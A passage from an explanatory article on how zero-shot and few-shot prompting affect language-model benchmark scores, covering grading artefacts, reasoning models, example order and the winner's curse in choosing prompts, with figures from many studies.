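The few-shot score was not the model's ceiling either. With tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising, Qwen3-8B reached 80.3% on sarcasm without any examples. That beats the 72.2% it got from examples and step-by-step reasoning together. (On types of question, the same technique cut its zero-shot score from 80.2% to 56.8%, so it is hardly a general remedy.)

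Which tests reasoning helps on also seems to depend, at least for small models, on whether the prompt contains examples. When Qwen3-8B classified news by topic, thinking step by step raised its zero-shot score by 5.7 points but lowered its 4-shot score by 1 point. When it classified questions by type, thinking step by step lowered the zero-shot score by 1.2 points and raised the 4-shot score by 9.8. Guo and colleagues, who ran their main experiments zero-shot, concluded that reasoning helps classification only sometimes.

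### Examples can help with half of a task

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) gave models prompts that each described a network of transfers between artificial bank accounts. The model had to decide whether a transaction was part of a money-laundering scheme and, if so, name the pattern, such as a "fan-out", in which one account sends money to many others.

The researchers tested seven open-weight reasoning models with and without 12 examples, keeping the instructions the same. Eight of the examples showed one laundering pattern each, and four showed legitimate transactions.

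On the larger test set, which has 3,753 transactions, all seven models named patterns better with the examples. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 5.3 points on average, and the biggest Qwen3.5 model gained the most, at 10.7 points. On the smaller set, six of the seven improved. The scores were very low to begin with, and even the best few-shot score was only 18.4.

Examples hardly helped detection. On the larger set, they changed F1 by −5.0 to +0.5 points across models. Without examples, most of the models flagged nearly every transaction as criminal and scored about 50. A program that flags everything gets exactly 50 on this set, because a third of the transactions are criminal. With examples, the models' scores stayed close to 50 or fell below it.

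A flaw in the prompts may explain much of this. They didn't identify the transaction to judge, because the placeholder "<ID>" was left where its identifier should have been. In 324 of the 3,753 cases, the transaction wasn't in the text at all. Twelve examples can show the model what a fan-out looks like, but not which transfer it is supposed to judge. The low detection scores in either setting therefore don't establish the limit of these models' ability.

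A length limit in the setup for Qwen3.5-27B also contributed to the largest fall. The 12 examples took up about 30,000 tokens, and many of the longer prompts exceeded the limit. In one few-shot run on the larger set, 38.7% of the model's requests returned nothing. The scoring software counted a missing verdict as "legitimate", so every criminal transaction among those requests became a miss.

### When the examples contain the missing information

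Some zero-shot prompts don't give the model enough information to answer well. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how Japanese high-school students had rated feedback on their biology answers. The students had rated six qualities, such as how easy the feedback was to understand, on a three-point scale. The few-shot prompt included six evaluations that the same student had given on other questions.

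The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model puts the ratings in the same order as the students did and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For individual ratings, the zero-shot correlation was around 0.1 for many models. Adding examples to the prompt raised it in every case. The highest correlation was 0.479, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, when the prompt also described the student's personality.

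As with the unpublished policy for routing complaints, the examples supplied information that the models lacked. Without examples, no model, however capable, could work out that a particular student is a generous marker, so it would be misleading to say that the zero-shot test understated these models.

The researchers then averaged the ratings by type of feedback and by quality to reduce the influence of any one student's habits. With these averages, examples often failed to improve the correlation for larger models and sometimes lowered it, but they improved it substantially for smaller models. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that large models may already implicitly represent an "average learner", and that individual examples disrupt this representation. The correlations are fairly noisy because they are based on only 36 averages.

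A second measure, the average distance between predicted and real ratings, gave nearly the opposite result for these averages. Examples reduced this distance for GPT-5 and the Gemini and Gemma models but tended to increase it for the two Qwen models. So for the larger models, examples often corrected how generous the ratings were without getting their order right.

### Hundreds of examples

If a few examples help, more might help further, and later models can read far longer prompts than GPT-3 could. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic study of prompts with hundreds of examples and found substantial improvements, according to the summary in *AdapShot* (2026). Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that as they added examples, scores kept rising, particularly on tasks with many possible labels, and the order of the examples mattered less.

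More recent results are mixed. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 200 questions from each of six tests:

| Test | Zero-shot (%) | 100 examples (%) | 200 examples (%) | 300 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
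| Following directions | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Average | 74.50 | 76.92 | 77.83 | 76.92 |

The average rose by 2.4 points with the first 100 examples and by another 0.9 with the second 100, then fell. In maths, the model gained eight points from the first 100 examples but had kept only half of that gain after the third 100. Examples slightly lowered the score on yes/no questions, where the passage already contains the information needed to answer. Each test has 200 questions, so each question is worth half a point and many of these differences reflect only a handful of answers.

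The same study also used a search program to pick the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300. The average score was 78.33%, slightly higher than with all 300 in the prompt. The differences between the best configurations were not statistically significant, so the result suggests only that five relevant examples can work about as well as hundreds of unselected ones, in a much shorter prompt.

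*Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) tested how well a model could use activity logs to predict which students would drop out of online courses. The model's F1 score (here from 0 to 1) was 0.84 zero-shot and dipped slightly with one example per category. It rose to 0.89 with three and peaked at 0.90 with five, then fell again with ten and with twenty. A tester who had tried only one example per category, or only twenty, would have underestimated how much examples could help.

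The researchers thought the longer prompt might explain the later decline. The length at which performance drops seems to depend on what the model must do with the examples. *AdapShot* cites a study by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which models could handle 64,000 tokens of examples when they only needed to find the ones most similar to the question, but some got worse at 16,000 tokens when they had to learn from all the examples together.

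Relevant examples can also lower accuracy if they are long and difficult. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) replaced random examples with ones retrieved from training problems that were hard for the model, and in some settings accuracy fell from 68.10% to 26.50%. The researchers attributed the drop to the length of the worked solutions and their tendency to distract the model from the problem it had to solve.

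### Two conclusions that depended on the prompt

In two older cases, researchers drew a general conclusion about language models that changed when somebody altered the prompt.

The first case is nested grammar. In "The keys that the man beside the cabinets holds are rusty", the verb "holds" must agree with "man" and the verb "are" with "keys", even though other nouns come in between. Earlier research suggested that language models handle such sentences less reliably than people do. Lampinen (2022) pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* that the people in that research had received instructions and training, while the models were tested zero-shot.

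Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt containing much less material than the people had received in training, and the models consistently did better than the people. A second look at the human data suggested that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment. The original comparison was between trained people and unprompted models, so it couldn't show which were better at grammar.

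The second case is tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for examples and gave awards to eleven tasks. In one, the model must treat "998+109" as text, without calculating, and give its first digit. The correct answer is 9, but a model that can do the sum may answer 1, the first digit of 1107.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion weights. With the original prompts, scores on four of the eleven tasks still fell as the models got larger. When the researchers added one solved example to each prompt, the trend on three of those tasks became U-shaped, falling at first and then rising for the largest models, and the trend on the fourth became flat. The largest model scored better with the example on all four.

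Their explanation, which they called speculative, is that each task contains a "distractor task", such as doing the sum. Small models can do neither task and score at about chance. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, so they get the real question wrong more often. Large models can ignore the distractor. A solved example helps them do so because its answer makes no sense as a solution to the distractor.

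One example changed the direction of the trends, but on three of the four tasks the 540-billion-weight model still did worse than the smallest, 1-billion-weight model, or not much better. Adding written reasoning to the example helped more. On two of the tasks, scores then rose steadily with model size and were much higher than with a plain example.

The prize's organisers accepted part of this in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They agreed that distractor tasks fit a U-shaped trend, but expected larger models to remain more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model contains instructions meant to hijack it. Prompt injection was one of the tasks whose trend became U-shaped when the prompt included an example.

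Wei and colleagues also noted that most users never put solved examples in their prompts, and for that reason thought the four tasks deserved further study. The zero-shot scores understated what PaLM could do, but they may still have fairly represented the answers someone typing those questions would get.

### Where to expect a positive gap

Zero-shot tests most clearly understate what base models can do, because these models rely on the prompt to set up a pattern. A zero-shot comparison with an instruction-tuned model is therefore likely to underrate the base model.

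Among the GPT-3 models, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores tended to grow with size, but in the recent comparisons of instruction-tuned models, mostly the smaller ones gained from examples. These findings are compatible if a model needs some ability to use examples and a sufficiently capable model can manage without them. The gap would then be largest for models of intermediate ability, with the exact point depending on the task.

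An unusual label scheme is almost certain to produce a gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses three datasets in which the model sorts questions or requests into categories named only by numbers. Only the examples show which number stands for which category, so a zero-shot model could only guess. Company codebooks and in-house categories pose a milder version of the same problem, and a written definition of each label may close part of the gap there.

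Zero-shot tests also understate what a model can do when the answer format is strict, especially when the grading software accepts only a single letter or an exact phrase. This gap is the easiest to remove without examples, because an instruction can list the permitted answers instead.

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores is often only a point or two when a strong instruction-tuned model gets a clear instruction and a familiar task, as was the case for GPT-5.2. On a test of a few hundred questions, evaluators need an error bar before they can conclude from a gap that small that the zero-shot score was too low.

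## When do examples lower the score?

Examples most clearly lower scores for models that already write out good solutions when given only the question. A few-shot test can therefore understate what these models can do. Most of the careful evidence comes from school mathematics.

### Mathematics problems

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested instruction-tuned models from 2024 on GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. The models included Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, and smaller models from Google and Mistral. Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

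GSM8K scores were higher with no examples than with eight standard ones once the researchers graded the boxed number in a solution instead of the last number. The examples had seemed to raise the scores at first because the grading software took the last number as the answer, which misjudged many zero-shot solutions that gave the answer in a box.

They then used the corrected grading throughout and chose eight examples in seven ways, such as picking the problems most similar to the question, picking those with the most reasoning steps, or picking at random. In most combinations of model and method, the examples left the score about the same or lowered it. Changing the number of examples produced a few gains of about 0.2 points on GSM8K. On MATH, nearly every few-shot prompt scored lower than zero-shot.

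Some weaker models scored significantly higher with examples, namely Llama 3.2 1B and two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. The corrected grading had removed most of the effect of format, so the examples probably helped these models reason.

Examples can change the results on many problems while barely changing the total score. Llama 3.1 8B solved 92 GSM8K problems only with examples and 91 only without them, so examples raised its total by one.

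*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* reports larger losses on GSM8K, in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights that also date from 2024. The researchers compared two sources of examples: worked solutions from the GSM8K training set, and solutions that the model had written itself. They kept only self-written solutions with the right final answer, drew the examples at random and averaged ten runs. The few-shot columns below use whichever number of examples, from 1 to 16, gave the best accuracy:

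| Model | Question only (%) | Question and "Let's think step by step" (%) | Dataset examples (%) | Model's own examples (%) | Model's own examples, written "step by step" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 83.6 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

Compared with the bare question, dataset examples lowered Qwen's score by one point and that of Mathstral, the mathematics specialist, by 9.6. (The paper's text gives Qwen a loss of about five points, but its table contains a higher few-shot score.) Dataset examples raised Llama's score by 13 points, but the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised it slightly more. Whether Llama's few-shot gap is positive or negative therefore depends on which zero-shot prompt the tester uses.

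The researchers explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A worked example guides the model to write out its steps, but it also gives the model extra things to do, such as matching the example's style, following its format and working out how it relates to the question. A model that writes out its steps anyway gains little from the guidance but is still distracted. Examples in the model's own words should distract it less, and Mathstral almost returned to its zero-shot score when given such examples.

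The experiment also shows how answer extraction can hide a loss. With one dataset example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the software looked for the dataset's special answer marker, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate the final number from the same solutions. With 16 examples, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. A tester who relied on the marker would have seen a large improvement even though the model's mathematics got slightly worse.

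### Reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and advised users not to give it examples. The model's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. The report gives no figures with this advice, and its results table includes a reading test with three examples. Evaluators have since moved towards zero-shot prompts more generally.

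Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, measured the effect on five smaller reasoning models. For each test question, they retrieved the most relevant solved problems from a large collection and added them to the prompt with R1's full reasoning. These solutions were long and careful, unlike the short ones in GSM8K.

Accuracy fell for all five models. On AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the size of any single loss there is uncertain, but accuracy fell on both tests.

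### A counting game and questions about government

Examples can also lower scores on tasks that need hardly any mathematics. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the commentary on a penalty shoot-out and asked who had won. Each side took five shots. One version used ordinary scoring, and six others changed something, for instance by awarding a point for each miss. For each version, every model answered 100 zero-shot prompts and 100 prompts with three examples.

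Average accuracy over all seven versions fell from 0.946 zero-shot to 0.818 with examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 on every version zero-shot, and between 0.88 and 0.98 with examples. Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, fell from 0.48 to 0.07 when misses earned points, and from 0.81 to 0.37 under ordinary rules. A few scores rose with examples. GPT-4.1 mini went from 0.78 to 0.98 when the lowest score won.

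The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers took the few-shot questions from the half that was hardest for the models. That can't explain R1's fall, since R1 had answered every zero-shot question correctly. It can't explain all of Gemma's fall under ordinary rules either. Gemma had missed 19 of 100 questions, so even if all 19 were in the harder half, it would have answered 62% of that half correctly.

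The models may have failed at the reasoning or only at the answer format. The prompt asked for reasoning and then the winner's name in curly brackets, and the researchers did not report how many answers broke this format. The average loss was 11.8 points under ordinary rules and 12.8 over all versions, so strange rules were not the main problem. Gemma's 7% is far below the 33% that random guessing among three outcomes would give. Many of its answers may have been unreadable, or it may have made a systematic mistake, such as reporting the winner of a match in the examples. Reading its wrong answers would probably settle the question. Albright and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this kind of few-shot prompt, but say they are not sure.

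Results were more mixed on questions that the public might ask about benefits, taxes or immigration. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a model to write over 22,000 such questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the British government's website. They tested 11 models both zero-shot and with three examples. The main test had 7,355 questions, but OpenAI's proprietary models answered only 500.

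Software split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the reference answer. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the model's claims that the reference supports with how fully they cover it. These are the average scores, along with the change in the number of claims per answer (changes calculated before rounding):

| Model | Zero-shot score | 3-shot score | Change in score | Change in claims |
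|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.799 | +0.054 | +1.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.860 | +0.031 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.787 | 0.800 | +0.013 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.797 | +0.010 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.810 | 0.820 | +0.010 | −1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.840 | −0.006 | −0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.863 | −0.010 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.803 | −0.012 | −0.63 |
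| o3 | 0.810 | 0.780 | −0.030 | +1.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.754 | −0.043 | −1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.797 | −0.045 | −3.41 |

Only six of the 11 scores fell with examples, and the average change was −0.003, although Majithia and colleagues describe the scores as lower with examples. The changes of about 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 could easily be noise in a sample of 500. Eight models declined more questions with examples than without, though none declined more than 1.6% of them.

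Length seems to matter more. Six models gave shorter answers with examples, and five of them scored lower. Four of the five that gave longer answers scored higher. The scoring method may contribute. Suppose the reference answer contains five facts. An answer with four claims, all supported, scores 0.89, while an answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 0.95. The shorter answer scores lower despite having no errors, so a drop on this test doesn't always mean the answers contain more false claims.

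### How examples might do harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and none has yet had a decisive test.

One possible explanation is that the model copies short solutions. If the examples give only answers, or very brief working, the model may skip steps it would otherwise have written out and make mistakes those steps would have prevented. *DeepSEA* (2026), an evaluation in Southeast Asian languages, fits this explanation. Three examples lowered scores on mathematics and science but raised them for most models on question answering and summarisation. The researchers suspect that the answer-only examples caused the drop, but they didn't try the same examples with full working. Short solutions can't be the only cause, because the long solutions from R1 also lowered scores.

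Examples may also lower the score because imitating an unfamiliar style is difficult or leads the model to work in a way that suits it less well. The comparison between dataset examples and the model's own partly tests this. Mathstral's best score was 9.4 points higher with its own examples, and nearly all its answers could be extracted in both cases, so extraction failures don't explain the difference. But solutions from the two sources may also differ in how much working they show. Examples in a familiar style can lower scores too. Two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested had been trained on R1's solutions, and they still scored lower when given solutions in that style.

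Models may also treat the examples as part of the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a test question about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which allows two in a row but not three. The example in the prompt had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied that rule to the chairs.

Their other main case is less convincing. The problem was about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 and divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, apparently borrowing the idea from an example. It may have copied this step without justifying it, but the step is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits then add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, which here can only be zero.

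Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out where the harm occurs. They divide the model's work into writing the reasoning and giving the answer, both of which can depend on the examples:

```
p(reasoning, answer | question, examples) =
    p(reasoning | question, examples)
    × p(answer | question, reasoning, examples)
```

In one experiment, a model reasoned with one example in the prompt. The example was then removed, and the model answered from only the question and its own reasoning. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt but still below the zero-shot score, which suggests that the example had affected the reasoning as well as the final answer.

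The same researchers then had models compare the example with the question, extract a useful strategy, and solve the question without seeing the example's solution. GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% zero-shot to 48% with this method. The example evidently contained useful information, although the extra reasoning steps may also have helped.

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested the effect of the examples' content more directly. Llama 3.3 70B sorted Ukrainian news by topic with 58.3% accuracy zero-shot and 55.9% with examples. When Ovcharov left the examples in the prompt but blocked the model's attention to them at the point where it chose its answer, accuracy rose to 59.3%. This is consistent with the content lowering the score, but the improvement was only seven questions out of 204, in a compressed version of one model.

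Ovcharov also replaced the examples with random text of the same length. The random text changed this model's internal state 79% as much as the examples did, so most of the change came from the longer prompt. Across ten models, those whose internal state changed more in response to the examples' content tended to gain more from the examples, so a large internal change is not by itself a sign of harm.

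The content of the examples seems to have little effect on some strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models usually changed little. This helps explain why examples did not improve accuracy on those problems, but it makes large drops in accuracy harder to explain.

The last explanation applies mainly to reasoning models, which are trained to check their own work. An example with a short, confident solution might suppress that checking. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) confirms that examples can do this. The explanation predicts that accuracy would then fall, but with worked examples, a 32-billion-weight version of R1 went from 414 reflections per question to fewer than three, and its accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%. A model that reflects 414 times on one question is probably stuck, which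 would explain why less checking helped in this case.

Results from GPT-5 only weakly support the explanation. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which the model predicted which of two research ideas would work better. Adding three examples changed its accuracy by +0.24 points at low reasoning effort, −0.58 at medium and −0.69 at high. Accuracy fell only at the two higher settings, where there is more reasoning to disrupt, but both losses were smaller than one point.

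*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite cause for Llama 3.3 70B. The model did worse on a classification task with examples than without, however many it was given, and worst with only a few. The researchers suggest that a few examples triggered deliberate reasoning, which made its labels less precise, and that more examples partly corrected this by making the format consistent. By contrast, Llama 4 Scout got worse as they added examples.

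Examples can lower scores even when neither written reasoning nor format is involved. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 models whether conclusions reasonably followed from statements such as "Birds fly", and limited the answers to "yes" or "no". Examples helped many weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, which gained 28.7 points. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, had the best zero-shot score, 96.5%, but lost 6.8 points with examples. They suggest that the examples may have added noise. Its score had little room to rise, and a bias towards one answer, like those found in GPT-3, could also have lowered it, but they didn't test for such a bias.

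### Tasks where strong models still gain

DeepSeek's claim that examples consistently hurt R1's performance is too broad. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 76.77% zero-shot and 91.29% with 30 examples when classifying Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. The examples probably showed R1 how the dataset separates neighbouring levels.

Examples also helped GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on one task and hurt it on another. They lowered its score on questions about government. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), the model tended to answer "no" when asked whether a phrase belonged to a particular linguistic category. Examples largely removed this tendency, and the model scored 84.4% overall. The few-shot prompt also restricted the answers to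 1 or 0, which may explain part of the improvement.

The number of examples can matter even when they supply useful conventions. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on marking radiology reports for mentions of change over time. The model's F1 score rose from 87.5 with no examples to 91.8 with three, then fell to 88.4 with five. On a related task, labelling how a disease had progressed, examples changed the score by no more than 0.2.

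These results suggest that the task matters as much as the strength of the model. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so examples can add only a method, and a strong model may already have a better one. Examples can also supply missing information when a task uses custom labels, as they can with the unpublished complaints policy. GPT-5.2's small gains from examples in text classification fit this pattern.

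Examples don't usually lower the scores of open models either. Nine of the ten models with usable results in Ovcharov's news test gained from examples, and the average gain was 24 points. On predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, the average gain was 3.4 points, and the two models that did worse lost a point or less. Ovcharov had cut the court examples to 300 characters each, which may have made them much less useful.

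In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, from 68.9% to 75.4%. The task was to answer questions about a person from sources that contradicted one another. The examples helped even though the model was already using its maximum reasoning setting. However, the comparison rests on a single run, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

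## How can a score overstate what a model can do?

When testers use the test questions to choose a prompt, the score can overstate how well the model would do with that prompt on new questions of the same kind. Even if the score is accurate for that prompt, the model can do worse when the wording or format changes. This often happens when the model's training resembles the test, which can raise zero-shot scores as well as few-shot ones.

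### The best of twenty prompts

Suppose a tester prepares twenty sets of examples and tries each on 100 questions. The sets are equally good: with any of them, the model would get 70% right over an endless supply of questions. On only 100 questions, luck moves each score up or down. The standard error, which is the typical size of that movement, is 4.6 points. The highest of twenty independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

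```
standard error      = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points
expected best score = 70 + 1.87 × 4.6      = 78.6
```

If the model's true zero-shot accuracy is also 70%, a tester who compares the best-scoring set of examples with a single zero-shot run should expect the few-shot score to be 8.6 points higher, even though the examples don't improve the model's accuracy.

This calculation assumes independent errors, as if each set of examples were tested on its own 100 questions. In practice testers use the same questions for every set, and a question that is hard with one set is usually hard with the others. Suppose the model always gets the same 60 questions right and the same 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Each set still has a true accuracy of 70%, but the scores can differ only on those 20 questions, so the expected best score is about 74%. If the examples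 never changed an answer, all twenty scores would be identical and picking the highest would not inflate the result.

Held-out questions remove the bias. The tester picks the winner on the first 100 questions and then runs it once on 100 others. The winner's luck doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new questions is 70%, though that score still has a standard error of 4.6 points. The held-out questions only work once. If the tester dislikes the result and goes back to try other prompts, they have become part of the choice. (The UK AI Security Institute keeps questions for choosing prompts apart from questions for testing them.)

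Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises even though the model's weights never change, because the researcher still uses the labelled data to make a choice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists reporting the winner's score on the same data as a common practice, and warns that an ordinary confidence interval around that score can also be too optimistic.

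*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the bias in scores from systems where a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. The system scored four new versions each round, always on the same small set of questions. The score on that set exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate questions by about as much as the researchers' model of random noise predicted.

### A comparison that favours few-shot prompts

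In *TransMode-LLM*, Zhang and Xu (2026) asked four older OpenAI models to predict how Americans had made a trip, such as by car, by school bus or on foot, from a short description of the traveller and the journey. They tried prompts with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 examples and compared the best of these five with a single zero-shot run. They report that examples improved accuracy by up to 42.9%.

They took the examples from training data but describe no separate questions for choosing how many to use, so they seem to have chosen the number using the test trips. There were also very few test trips. At the smallest of their four sample sizes, every accuracy they report for a language model is a multiple of 5 points, which implies only 20 test trips. The steps between scores at the larger sizes imply 40, 100 and 200. The 42.9% improvement is a rise from 35% to 50%, or from 7 correct trips to 10.

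The table compares the average gain over the four models with the gain to expect from luck if the examples did nothing. The last column assumes a true accuracy of 45% in every setting and independent errors:

| Sample size | Test trips (inferred) | Average gain from the best few-shot prompt (points) | Expected gain from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 40 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
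| 500 | 100 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

At every size, luck alone could have produced a larger gain than the one Zhang and Xu found. The models answered questions about the same trips in each setting, so the gain luck could produce is actually smaller than estimated. Some of the gain they found may therefore be real, but we can't tell from the accuracies.

Zhang and Xu picked the number of examples by accuracy, so their macro-averaged F1 scores should benefit less from lucky choices and are better evidence. This measure gives walking and school buses as much weight as cars, and it was higher with examples in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The examples may well have helped the models recognise the rarer ways of travelling.

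Few-shot prompting lowered accuracy in only one case. On 200 trips, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 57.5% zero-shot and 54.0% with its best few-shot prompt, even though the method of comparison favoured few-shot prompting.

### The order of the examples

In the calculation above, every set of examples was equally good. Real prompts differ in quality, sometimes enormously, so some of the gain from choosing between them can be real and some can be due to chance.

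*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested prompts containing the same four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. The same models classified over 85% of new reviews correctly with some orders but around 50%, no better than guessing, with others. Adding more examples raised the scores but did not remove the variation.

They also tried to find good orders without using any labels beyond those in the examples. A bad order usually makes a model give nearly every text the same label. So they had the model write artificial reviews, and preferred the orders with which it spread its labels most evenly over them. This method can't exploit luck on the test questions because it never uses their answers. For comparison, the researchers also picked the orders that scored highest on the 256 test questions themselves:

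| Model and task | All orders, average (%) | Orders chosen without test answers (%) | Orders chosen by test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights, film reviews | 66.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion weights, film reviews | 78.0 | 80.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, film reviews | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, subjective or objective text | 71.2 | 76.3 | 81.1 |

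For GPT-2, the method without test answers achieved 15.0 of the 19.3 points, so most of that improvement must be real. For the smaller GPT-3, it achieved only 2.2 of the 11.8 points. Luck on 256 questions would add less than 4 points, so the method evidently missed some good orders. Luck could easily produce the largest model's gain of 0.8 points on film reviews.

An order of examples that works well for one model may be useless for another. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-weight version. The rankings of the 24 orders on the two GPT-3 models had a correlation of 0.05. A developer who always sends the same prompt to the same model can keep the benefit of a good order, but the score is a poor guide to how other models or prompts will perform. *Order Matters* (2025) still found that order has a significant effect and that orders that work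 well everywhere are hard to identify.

### Labelled data that the prompt doesn't show

Choosing a prompt with five examples may have taken hundreds of labelled questions. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning, and include the GPT-3 paper in this category because Brown and colleagues used development questions to choose prompts. In "true" few-shot learning, the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data available, even for choosing the prompt.

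To see how much this matters, the researchers tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion weights on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. For each kind, they had about 12 wordings of the prompt and five examples. One way to choose a wording from so little data is cross-validation. They put four examples in the prompt, recorded how probable the model made the correct answer to the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They then picked the wording that made the correct answers most probable.

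Wordings chosen this way scored an average of 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Across models, the chosen wording had a roughly 27% chance of scoring about 13 points below the average wording. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently improve the results.

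Some of the 5-to-7-point shortfall is probably the winner's curse, because the "best" wording was the one with the highest accuracy on the test questions (120 for each kind of fact). But the best wordings for one model also tended to work for others of similar size, which suggests some wordings really were better.

Perez and colleagues found the same problem in ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples and then had the best few-shot results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. Its average was 77.2 when they used many extra labelled questions to choose its settings, and 73.0 when they used cross-validation on the 32 examples. That put it behind two earlier methods, with published scores of 74.1 and 76.8. (They didn't rerun those methods under the same restriction, so the new ranking isn't quite fair either.)

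Zero-shot scores can involve hidden tuning too. OpenAI's image model CLIP had a high zero-shot score on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Perez and colleagues found from CLIP's code that the developers had tuned the wording of the prompts and labels on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million labelled images. The developers attributed a 5% gain to tuning the prompts.

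Tuning on separate questions doesn't make a score wrong. A company with a thousand labelled complaints should use them to find a good prompt, and if it tests that prompt on held-out complaints, the score will fairly estimate how well it works. But it would be a mistake to expect the same score for a company with only five labelled complaints. This is why Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and counting the labelled questions used for tuning as examples.

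### Training data that contains the task

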